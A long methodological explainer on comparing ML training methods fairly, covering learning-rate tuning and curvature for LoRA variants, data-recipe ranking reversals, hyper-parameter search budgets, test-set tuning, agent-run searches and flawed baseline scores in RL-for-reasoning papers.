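The proposed explanation is that some methods start where the loss, the error that training reduces, curves more sharply. Suppose a model has one weight θ and its loss is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

If the learning rate η equals 1/λ, where λ is the curvature, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther from it than before. So if the curvature is ten times as high, the learning rate must be a tenth as large.

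A real model has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The sharpest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. It equals λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This gives the approximate rule

best learning rate ∝ 1 / λ_max

Lee and colleagues estimated λ_max at the start of training for one type of weight matrix in Qwen3-0.6B.

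| Method | Curvature relative to LoRA | Best learning rate relative to LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | About 2 times as high | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | About 2 times as high | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | About 10 times as high | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | Up to 100 times as high | 18.2 times lower |

PiSSA's higher curvature can be explained by its starting values. Small changes dB and dA change the correction by about dB·A + B·dA. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so B·dA is initially zero. In PiSSA, both matrices start with the largest components of W, so a step of the same size changes the model's output more.

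The rule predicts the direction of every difference in the table, but not always the size. One reason could be that curvature changes during training, while these estimates describe only the start. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The measurements also don't explain differences between LoRA and methods such as DoRA, which can start with the same curvature as LoRA and differ later.

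An approximate rule is still useful for choosing where to start a learning-rate search, and estimating the curvature for one layer took about 10 minutes on a single GPU. The rule can't replace the search, because following it exactly for LoRA-GA or OLoRA could give a learning rate several times too low.

### Differences that remain at different ranks

Some differences between methods remained after Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately at ranks from 4 to 256 on Gemma-3-1B. In mathematics, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind plain LoRA at ranks of 32 or below, but 0.22 points ahead at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. MiLoRA tended to do better at low ranks and lose its advantage at high ones. DoRA was also strongest at low ranks, and led by 1.1 points at rank 8. Init[AB] did best at medium ranks, and at rank 128 it led by 0.52 points in mathematics and 1.26 in programming.

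PiSSA's lead at rank 128 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was almost 0.8 points for both PiSSA and LoRA at their best learning rates. DoRA's larger lead at rank 8 is a better reason for further testing, especially for someone whose hardware limits them to low ranks. But a paper that tested DoRA only at rank 8 would have no basis for claiming an advantage at rank 128.

Rank also changes the best learning rate. Plain LoRA needed a learning rate 5.6 times as high at rank 4 as at rank 256. If researchers increase the rank without retuning, the higher rank can seem to bring no benefit because the old learning rate is too high for it. Lee and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why several earlier studies found no steady improvement with rank.

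### A ranking of training data that reverses

The same problem arises when researchers compare training data instead of training methods. Developers often test data recipes, which are ways of selecting, filtering and mixing text, by training a small model on each. They then use the best recipe to train a large model, and another team tunes that model's hyper-parameters for the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the small runs should therefore predict which recipe will be best after tuning.

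The researchers tested 23 recipes for pre-training data. Ten used different mixtures of sources, three were existing collections of web text, six applied quality filters of varying strictness, and four removed different amounts of repetitive text. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the large models had 774 million and 1 billion. The researchers tuned the large models' learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) separately for each recipe.

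In one test, a small change in the learning rate reversed which of two datasets was better for training GPT2-Small, a model with 125 million parameters. At the lower rate, the model did better when trained on the web-text collection DCLM than on a version with stricter removal of repetition, but at the slightly higher rate the stricter version gave better results. The reversal appeared in both the validation loss (the error on text kept out of training) and the average score on five benchmarks, with three seeds for each setting.

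Another reversal occurred with a 1-billion-parameter model. At a high learning rate of 3e-3, a mixture of 70% higher-quality and 30% lower-quality text appeared to be the best of six. When each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, the 70:30 mixture had a loss more than 0.05 higher than a 50:50 mixture.

Wang and colleagues explain such reversals by approximating how one update changes the validation loss:

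Δℓ ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

- η is the learning rate.
- a is the alignment between the update and the direction that would reduce the validation loss. In full it is ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ, the product of the slopes of the validation loss and the training loss.
- b is the effect of curvature along the update, ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ, where H is the Hessian of the validation loss.

At a very small η, the squared term almost disappears, so the dataset with the larger a looks better. As η grows, curvature matters more. Suppose dataset 1 has a = 3 and b = 40, while dataset 2 has a = 2 and b = 10. A more negative change is better.

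| Learning rate | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.028 | −0.020 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.100 | −0.150 | 2 |
| Best rate for each | −0.113 | −0.200 | 2 |

The order changes at a learning rate of about 0.067, where the two predicted changes are equal.

### The very small learning rate as a remedy

Tuning every small model for every data recipe would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 1e-5 and 1e-6 for language-model pre-training. This is too slow for fully training a useful model, but the small models are only used to rank the data.

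They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With usual learning rates, the correlation between the ranking from small models and the ranking from a tuned large model was below 0.75. At rates below 1e-4, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model.

The paper is inconsistent about which learning rate produced its best-known result, a correlation above 0.95 between GPT2-Small and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The introduction gives 1e-5, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 1e-6. Both are within the recommended range, so the practical advice doesn't depend on which is correct. Anyone reproducing the figure should test both.

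The one-step formula explains why rankings reverse, but it doesn't by itself justify the remedy. In the example above, dataset 1 does better at the very small learning rate, although dataset 2 is better when each has its best rate. The support for the remedy comes from the experiments and from a proof for a simplified type of network. The proof shows that if such a network is wide enough, two datasets rank in the same order at a small enough learning rate as they would in an infinitely wide version. The experiments covered models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on each text only once, so they don't show whether the remedy works for much larger models or repeated data.

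Using the same shortcut to compare training methods would be a mistake. At 2e-6, the lowest learning rate tested on Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA led plain LoRA by 16.65 points, but the lead disappeared with tuning. PiSSA's starting values made it learn faster at low rates, but that speed is little evidence of how well it could eventually do. Wang and colleagues varied the data but not the training method, so their results don't address this problem.

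### When settings decide which instruction data looks better

Comparisons of fine-tuning data can produce the same kind of contradiction. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) compares two sets of 1,000 examples that teach a model to follow instructions. LIMA contains examples that people selected for quality and variety. Alpaca-Longest contains the longest examples from the larger Alpaca dataset. Its creators had reported that it worked better than LIMA.

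Moon and colleagues first looked at the settings in earlier studies of this kind. Seven of the ten that trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 general examples made 3 passes through the data, while the others made 8 or 15. Batch sizes ranged from 8 to 128. For Mistral 7B, the highest learning rate was 25 times the lowest. The studies mostly gave no reason for their choices.

They then chose two common values for each of four hyper-parameters: the learning rate, the way it changes during training, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. This gave 16 settings. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset under every setting, and GPT-4o judged which of the two models answered better on three sets of prompts.

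Alpaca-Longest won on all three sets under five settings, and LIMA did so under two. The other nine settings produced no consistent winner. A researcher could therefore have supported either dataset, or reported no clear difference, without changing the base model, the data or the test.

Comparisons between settings help to explain LIMA's wins. On the 180 prompts of one test set, both settings that favoured LIMA produced worse answers than the reference setting, whichever dataset the model was trained on, but the drop was larger for Alpaca-Longest. Under one of these settings, LIMA looked better because the poor setting harmed its model less. The model trained on LIMA lost to its reference version by 109 prompts to 61, while the model trained on Alpaca-Longest lost by 145 to 30.

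The best settings in the experiment were the same for both datasets and used 15 passes, five times as many as most earlier studies. Comparing the datasets at those settings therefore gives the same result as tuning each one separately within the 16 settings. Moon and colleagues conclude that Alpaca-Longest is arguably better at those settings, in agreement with its creators. But their experiment also shows that another team could have reported the opposite by fixing different settings.

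Researchers who can't tune every method can run all of them at two or three widely spaced learning rates and report every score. If the winner changes, they should state the rate at which each method won. If the same method wins every time, its lead is more credible, but the baseline's best rate could still lie outside the range tested.

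## Running a fair hyper-parameter search

In a tuned comparison, the search itself can favour one method through its ranges, its budget, or the way researchers pick and report the winner. A fair search has six steps:

1. Decide which settings to tune for each method, and fix the rest.
2. Centre the ranges on values that suit each method.
3. Give every method the same number of trials or the same compute.
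4. Choose the best setting on validation problems, which are separate from the test problems.
5. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, widen the range and search again.
6. Retrain with the chosen setting and new training seeds, and report the test scores of those runs.

### Settings and ranges

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* divides hyper-parameters into scientific, nuisance and fixed ones. Scientific hyper-parameters are the ones the experiment compares, here the training method. Nuisance hyper-parameters, such as the learning rate, could distort the comparison, so researchers tune them separately for each method. Fixed hyper-parameters stay the same throughout, so the result may not hold at other values.

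The learning rate nearly always belongs in the search. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested four optimisers on nine tasks and found that the learning rate was consistently one of the two most important hyper-parameters. Most of the optimisers were also sensitive to momentum, which sets how much of the earlier updates carries over into the next one.

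Researchers should check that the chosen setting lets the new method take effect. The optimiser AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. One entry in AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how quickly training algorithms reach a target score, phased in this average over 500,000 steps. The tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average contributed almost nothing. The entry came second of 13 with a score of 0.52, but it was essentially well-tuned AdamW, so crediting AdEMAMix with second place would be a failure of construct validity. Another entry that did use the slow average scored 0.25 and came twelfth.

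Learning rates should be spaced by a constant factor. Drawing rates evenly between 1e-6 and 1e-3 puts about 90% of them above 1e-4, while drawing them evenly on a logarithmic scale puts a third of them there. The centre of the range also matters. PiSSA's best rate was a tenth of plain LoRA's, so it would fall at the edge of a range extending tenfold either side of LoRA's best rate. Giving each method its own range, equally wide on the logarithmic scale, avoids this.

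### How the best DPO settings move

A search range that works well for one base model can miss the best value for another. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, studied this for DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. Using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they varied the learning rate and β, which sets the balance between fitting the pairs and staying close to the starting model.

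On the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO added 176 points to the Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons of answers. The best and worst settings were 295 points apart, and the worst ones left the model rated lower than before DPO.

On chat benchmarks, the estimated best learning rate rose from the smallest model to the second smallest, then fell as size increased further. Nine settings ranked similarly on the two smallest models (a rank correlation of 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between a model in one group and a model in the other was negative. When Mahadik and colleagues averaged all eleven benchmarks, the setting chosen for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine for the 4-billion one. The ranking also changed with the training data. For the two largest models, the best setting on one set of preference pairs was the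 worst on another.

In the main experiment, the best β across all benchmarks was 0.01 at every size. This was the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower. Mahadik and colleagues recommend extending the range when this happens. They trained each setting with only one seed, so some of the changes in ranking could be noise.

Validation loss, here measured on preference pairs, was a poor guide to the best settings. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, the setting with the lowest loss averaged 0.53 across all benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst of all on chat. One reason is that β is part of the loss. For a single pair,

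loss = −log σ(β · Δ)

- σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one.

If Δ is 10, the loss is 0.64 with β at 0.01 and 0.51 with β at 0.04, even though the model's treatment of the two answers is the same in both cases. Even among settings with the same β, the loss did not reliably predict benchmark scores, since the correlation between lower loss and better scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67. The loss measures how well a model separates two existing answers, not how well it writes its own.

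For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4e-7 on chat benchmarks and 2e-6, five times as high, on benchmarks with fixed answers. Researchers should therefore choose hyper-parameters using the kind of benchmark their claim is about.

Short runs can reduce the compute a search needs. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. That is enough to discard weak settings early, but not to be sure which setting is best.

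### Equal trials, equal compute and the number of settings

Counting trials, like counting training steps, ignores how much compute each one takes. If a run of M takes 1.3 times as many GPU-hours as a baseline run, 16 trials of M use as much compute as about 21 trials of the baseline. When the claim is that M is worth using, giving both methods equal compute is usually fairer, because people who tune M pay for GPU-hours.

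Equal trials can also be unfair when one method has more hyper-parameters. Suppose a run succeeds only if every hyper-parameter falls in the best third of its range, and M has two of them while the baseline has four. A random trial succeeds with a probability of 1/9 for M and 1/81 for the baseline. With 16 trials each, the chance of finding at least one good setting is

- M: 1 − (8/9)¹⁶ ≈ 85%
- Baseline: 1 − (80/81)¹⁶ ≈ 18%

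The baseline would need about 152 trials to have the same chance as M. If both methods are equally good when tuned, M will usually win this comparison because it is easier to tune. Easier tuning is an advantage for someone with 16 trials, but the win doesn't show that M can reach a higher score.

Past experience also complicates the budget. A popular method may come with search ranges that other researchers have narrowed over years, and nobody counts that work in the budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Show Your Work* that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. They point out that the result is still clear if the method with the smaller budget wins, because a larger budget for it would not change the verdict. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could be the reason.

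### The expected best score at each budget

Dodge and colleagues propose reporting a curve instead of a single winner. For each number of trials n, the curve gives the validation score that a researcher should expect from the best of n random settings. It needs no extra training, because the runs from one random search are enough to estimate it:

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

- v is each score that occurred in the search.
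- P(V ≤ v) is the share of runs that scored v or less, and P(V < v) the share that scored less than v.

The expression in brackets is the probability that v is the highest of n scores. If four runs scored 40, 44, 46 and 50, the expected best score is 45.0 with one trial and 47.0 with two.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula can count the same run twice in one draw. Averaging the better score over the six pairs of different runs removes the bias and gives 47.7 for two trials. The two estimates differ less when the search has many more runs than n.

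Which of two methods scores higher can depend on the search budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on sentence sentiment classification. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher expected score for larger budgets.

As with LoRA and PiSSA, the result depends on the ranges searched, and a curve can't predict scores for more trials than the search ran. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, so it doesn't suit a search that uses earlier results to pick the next setting. Papers often omit the information readers need to check these limits. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges.

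Kasimbeg and colleagues drew such curves for four optimisers, testing 100 hyper-parameter settings for each on the nine AlgoPerf tasks. Their score is the time allowed for a task divided by the time needed to reach its target, so a higher score means faster training. A setting fails if its average score is 0.2 or less.

| Optimiser | Hyper-parameters searched | Settings that failed | Score with one setting for all tasks | Score with the best setting for each task |
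|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo had the highest expected score for up to five trials because almost any setting worked, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more trials. Muon was fastest when tuned separately for each task, and NAdamW was fastest when all tasks shared one setting. The number of hyper-parameters explains only part of these differences, since DiLoCo had one more than NAdamW and failed far less often. The width of the search ranges may also have contributed.

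AlgoPerf's rules make the search range part of the method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes the original rules. Everyone who enters an algorithm also submits the ranges to search, which must be the same for every task. The organisers draw 20 settings from these ranges, choose the one that reaches a validation target fastest, and record how long that setting takes to reach a separate test target. They repeat the search five times and use the median time. A second set of rules allows no outside tuning, so any time an algorithm spends trying settings counts towards its result.

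The first competition reduced the number of trials in each search from 20 to five but still repeated the search five times. Entries were scored on the median of the five searches, so an entry had to reach the target in at least three of them to pass. On one image-recognition task, only one entry did. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, name three others that reached the target at least once. All four would have passed if the organisers had used the best search instead of the median.

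### Why the best of many runs looks too good

Choosing the best of many runs inflates a score in the same way as choosing the best checkpoint. Suppose researchers try 16 settings that are all equally good, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run exceeds the mean by

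1.766 × 1.5 ≈ 2.6 points

If researchers compare the best of 16 runs of a method with a single run of an equally good baseline, they will see a false gain of 2.6 points on average. If the baseline gets four runs, its best run exceeds its mean by about 1.5 points on average, which still leaves a false gain of 1.1. If both get 16 runs, the two biases cancel on average.

A separate test set removes only part of the bias. Suppose the standard deviation of 1.5 points combines 1.2 points from training seeds, which make some models better than others, with 0.9 points of measurement error from the choice of validation problems (1.2² + 0.9² = 1.5²). The winner of 16 runs is then partly a better model and partly lucky with the problems. On new problems, its expected lead over the mean falls from 2.6 to 1.7 points. A developer who releases that particular model keeps the remaining lead, but the lead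 isn't evidence for the setting or the method, and it disappears when the researchers retrain with a new seed.

The calculation gives the worst case, because it assumes that every setting is equally good and that the noise is independent. If one setting is clearly the best, it tends to win on any set of problems, and luck matters less. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the gain from choosing on the test data instead of on validation data, over 58 classification datasets. The gain averaged 0.11 points with 2 candidates and 0.27 with 80, which is about a fifth of the 1.30 points that a bound based on independent noise gives.

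### Tuning on the test set

Some researchers choose settings using the same problems on which they report results. The developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, kept the checkpoint with the best validation score and reported that score. In October 2026, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this matters by training 36,000 model variants on two image-style benchmarks and three language tasks. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, they ran 30 random searches of 30 settings. From each search, they selected the variant with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, then compared their test scores.

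| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Searches with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MRPC (detecting paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

Overfitting to the test set was statistically significant for every architecture, but it was usually smaller than the variation between runs. In many searches, both rules picked the same setting, so tuning on the test set gave no advantage. When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the top architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The full ranking was unchanged on three of them, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places.

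A ranking of methods is reliable only if every method is tuned the same way. On MRPC, BERT-base scored 0.5 points lower than MobileBERT when both were tuned on validation data. If only BERT-base had been tuned on the test set, it would have scored 0.9 points higher than MobileBERT.

Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test as long as they say so, but this goes too far for many comparisons of training methods. The best and worst architectures on MRPC were almost 5 points apart, while two training methods often differ by less than 1 point, a gap that is easier to reverse. The gain from tuning on the test was largest relative to noise on the small language tasks, and a test like AIME has only 30 problems. The experiment also used random search, which can't react to test scores, whereas a person or an agent who sees them can adjust the next trial. It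 didn't cover many teams tuning on one test for years either.

### When only one side has been tuned

The bias matters more when researchers compare a tuned system with an untuned one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this "winner's curse" by tuning the prompts, not the weights, of 11 language models. For each model, an automatic tuner produced a shortlist of prompts, which the researchers scored on separate mathematics and law questions.

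A correction called SIREN keeps the shortlist of prompts fixed and randomly splits the questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure the weighted score, and it then averages the ten results. The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a reference value calculated with the same weighting. The best prompt's score agreed with the reference on whether tuning had helped in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN. In one case, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 19.3% after tuning by the reference measure, but the best prompt's score of 21.4% made the small loss look like a gain.

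Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points isn't bias, because SIREN's result is close to an average over the shortlist, and a good prompt really is better than that average. SIREN gives a prompt that scores 30% only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 20%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler procedure that picks the best prompt on one half of the data and scores it on the other. The best prompt's original score exceeded this result by 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, which is a better estimate of the bias.

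The results on test-set tuning apply when researchers rank methods tuned with the same search on the same data, because similar biases then cancel. They need to correct for the winner's curse when they report the score itself, or compare a tuned model with an untuned base model or someone else's published baseline. For a new training method, the simplest correction is to retrain at the chosen setting and score the resulting model on problems not used in the search.

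### Letting an agent run the search

Language-model agents can now run the search, but they are more likely than random search to overfit because they use each result to design the next trial. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, it cut the error on the six models it could see from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh, held-out model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

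An agent that tunes hyper-parameters can also get credit for gains that came from its starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that a language model's apparent advantage in tuning models for tabular data came from the default setting it started with. The language model's own proposals added at most 0.4 points on the validation measure and nothing measurable on new data. Ordinary search from the same default caught up within a few trials. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) gave a language model and a standard search the same starting point and search ranges, and there the language model reached a lower validation loss in 10 trials (0.978) than the standard search did in 30 (0.981). That comparison tested only one training configuration.

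Bugs can affect many runs in an automated search before anyone notices. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports that three bugs changed the settings in about 8,975 of 10,469 experiments before a person found the cause. Researchers should therefore check that each run used the settings the agent requested.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNE*, offer a good model for comparing automated searches. ATTUNE is an Amazon agent that makes training faster without trying to make the trained model better. Their comparison with other tuners on large models followed five rules:

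| Rule | Error it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| Every tuner starts from the same training configuration | Crediting the search for a good starting point |
| Every tuner has the same GPU-hour budget, 30 times the cost of one baseline run | Crediting the search for extra compute |
| Every tuner runs three separate searches | Relying on one lucky search |
| A gain counts only if it exceeds the noise in repeated baseline runs, with a minimum of 3% | Accepting a lucky measurement |
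| At the end, the researchers measure the baseline and all winners again, in alternation | Reporting inflated search scores, or changes in the cluster's speed |

ATTUNE raised training speed by 164% on one model, compared with 56% for the next-best tuner, and by 34% on another, compared with 8%. On a third model, the difference in speed between its best candidate and the original configuration was within the noise, so it kept the original and reported no gain.

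The searches had equal budgets but differed in other ways. ATTUNE could change any option in the training software, while a rival agent could change only 11. ATTUNE also had a catalogue of lessons from earlier searches, and the budget didn't include the work of building it. When Fan and colleagues restricted ATTUNE to the same 11 options, it did much worse on one model and about equally well on another. The equal-budget comparison supports the whole system, but it doesn't show that the agent would be better at searching the same options.

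The same rules can apply to a comparison of training methods. The agent should tune the baseline and M with the same budget and no access to the test problems, and it should include every failed run in its log. The researchers can then retrain each method's best configuration with new seeds and test the resulting models together.

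## Scoring the model the same way before and after training

A gain is the difference between two scores, so anything that lowers the base model's score makes training look more effective. This can happen even when both models are given the same test, because the test may suit the trained model better. RLVR rewards only answers that a program can find, so it also teaches the model to put its answers in a form the program can read. If researchers then test both models with a similar program, only the trained model has been taught to answer in that form.

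Suppose a base model solves 60% of problems, but the answer extractor finds only 70% of those correct answers, so the model scores 42%. After training, the model solves 62% and the extractor finds every answer. The reported gain is 20 points, although the share of problems the model solves rose by only 2 points.

| Part of the test | How it can lower the base model's score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | It doesn't ask for the answer format that the extractor expects |
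| Chat template | It adds or removes an instruction without the researchers noticing |
| Sampling settings | They differ from those the model's developer recommends |
| Length limit | It cuts the model off before it gives an answer |
| Answer extractor | It doesn't look where the model writes its answers |

### Seven papers with low starting scores

In the May 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for the model before RL training with a score for the same model from its developer or from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores than these sources. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured model before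 training, so a better test set-up alone would have raised the score more than the training did.

One of the seven was the study of random rewards, in which Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500. The standardised score was 64.3%, and two other RL papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, reported about 64% for the same model. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from rewarding correct answers falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained only to put its answers in a box reached 63.2%, 1.1 points below the untrained model's standardised score.

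According to a summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the suspected causes differ between the other papers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* scored a base model that did not follow the required answer format on GSM8K. With boxed answers, the base model did better than the trained one. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its base model without solved examples in the prompt. When the prompt included solved examples, the base model matched or beat the trained one. For VeriFree and a paper on entropy minimisation, the suspected cause was a temperature (the setting for how random the output is) at or near zero. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also reported unusually low starting scores, possibly because it used different settings, such as temperature and prompt style, when testing the untrained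 and trained models.

The seventh paper trained a model on a single problem. The summary cites a temperature setting such as 0.1 as a cause, but the paper lists a temperature of 0 for MATH-500 and 0.6 for the smaller competitions. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the suspected causes are partly guesses.

The essay's comparison is also weak because it takes the trained model's score from one test and the base model's score from another, and the better test might also have raised the trained model's score. Qwen's official scores come from prompts with solved examples, while some of the trained models had none. Chandak and colleagues accept that this is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few solved examples in the prompt. Their evidence shows that the papers had not established how large their gains were, but not that the training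 had no effect. They ask researchers to release model weights and individual outputs so that others can check.

### A meaningless prompt that added 19.4 points

Two of the criticised groups have since published evidence on the question. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts, including the one from *A Sober Look*.

| Prompt | Score (%) | Outputs with an answer the extractor could find (%) |
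|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's, which puts Qwen's request after the question | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| *A Sober Look*'s, which gives detailed format instructions | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| A paragraph of lorem ipsum, the filler text that designers use | 68.8 | 84.1 |

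The filler text, which is unrelated to mathematics, raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training. It also beat every prompt written for the task. The Spurious Rewards team warns that this sensitivity to the prompt leads different papers to report different baseline scores for the same model.

Answer format explains little of the 19.4 points. With the default prompt, the extractor found an answer in 78.9% of outputs and the model scored 49.4%, so about 63% of the extracted answers were right. At the same accuracy, finding an answer in 84.1% of outputs would raise the score to only 52.7%, a gain of 3.3 points. The filler text must have changed how the model worked on the problems, but Shao and colleagues don't know how. They also note that other random text doesn't always help, so the 19.4 points come from a prompt that happened to work well.

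Training reduced the differences between prompts. Models trained and tested with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended up with similar scores. If all three reached 78.5%, the gain from the same training would be 29.1 points with the default prompt, 22.7 with "Math Problem:" and 15.3 with SimpleRL-Zoo's. This partly supports both sides. Training improved the model under several prompts, as Shao and colleagues maintain, but the default prompt made the improvement look almost twice as large as the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt would have.

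The chat template can make such differences hard to notice. *A Sober Look* gave the model no system message (the general instruction that comes before a conversation). In that case, Qwen2.5-Math's template inserts its own, which asks for a boxed answer. A researcher who reads only the evaluation code could miss that instruction.

### When the base model never finishes its answer

The other response came from the group that trained on a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. To see how much of this gain came from format, they also trained the model with a reward for any answer that the extractor could find, right or wrong. That model reached 65.0%, so learning to give a readable answer could account for 29.0 of the 37.6 points. The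 abstract of the NeurIPS version gives the remaining 8.6 points as the improvement beyond format correction. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average gain was 18.1 points, 7.0 of them beyond format correction.

The untrained model seldom lost credit for writing a correct answer outside the box. Wang and colleagues had a larger language model, QwQ-32B, look for a correct answer anywhere in each output. It scored the untrained model at 35.8%, almost the same as the extractor's 36.0%. They suggest that repetition was part of the problem. Up to about 40% of the untrained model's outputs repeated the same text at the end, which could keep it from reaching an answer. The rate was about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2% for a Llama model.

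Unfinished answers also affect which problems appear to improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) looked at problems that this same 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely solves. The more often the model failed to finish with a boxed answer before RL, the more its score on that problem tended to rise afterward, though the correlation was weak (0.26).

A single solved example in the prompt produced much of the same improvement as RL. Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their one training problem and a solution the model had written. Its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RL on that problem. The smaller model fell further short of its RL score, reaching 59.0% with the example and 72.8% after RL.

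However, scores depend on the choice of example. Qwen's four official examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score to only 59.2% and lowered its score on the AMC competition from 35.3% to 20.9%. Researchers who used those examples for every benchmark would have understated the base model's performance on AMC.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that starting a model's answer with a cue of a few words explained a large part of the gain from RL, and in several cases matched it. None of the openings tested worked on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments applied RL directly to pre-trained models, so they don't show that a cue could replace a longer post-training process.

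### The same answer in a different place

A scorer can also miss correct answers because of where a model writes them. Lyu (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, New Box* by scoring the same outputs twice. In one example, a school science question about a runner's average speed, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that looks only inside boxes counts just the second.

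Lyu first scores both models with h, an extractor from public code, and then with ω (omega), a fixed extractor that applies the same broader rules to both. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. If it finds no such letter, the answer counts as wrong.

- Reported gain = accuracy(trained, h) − accuracy(base, h)
- Fixed-extractor gain = accuracy(trained, ω) − accuracy(base, ω)
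- Format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain
- Format share = format gain / reported gain

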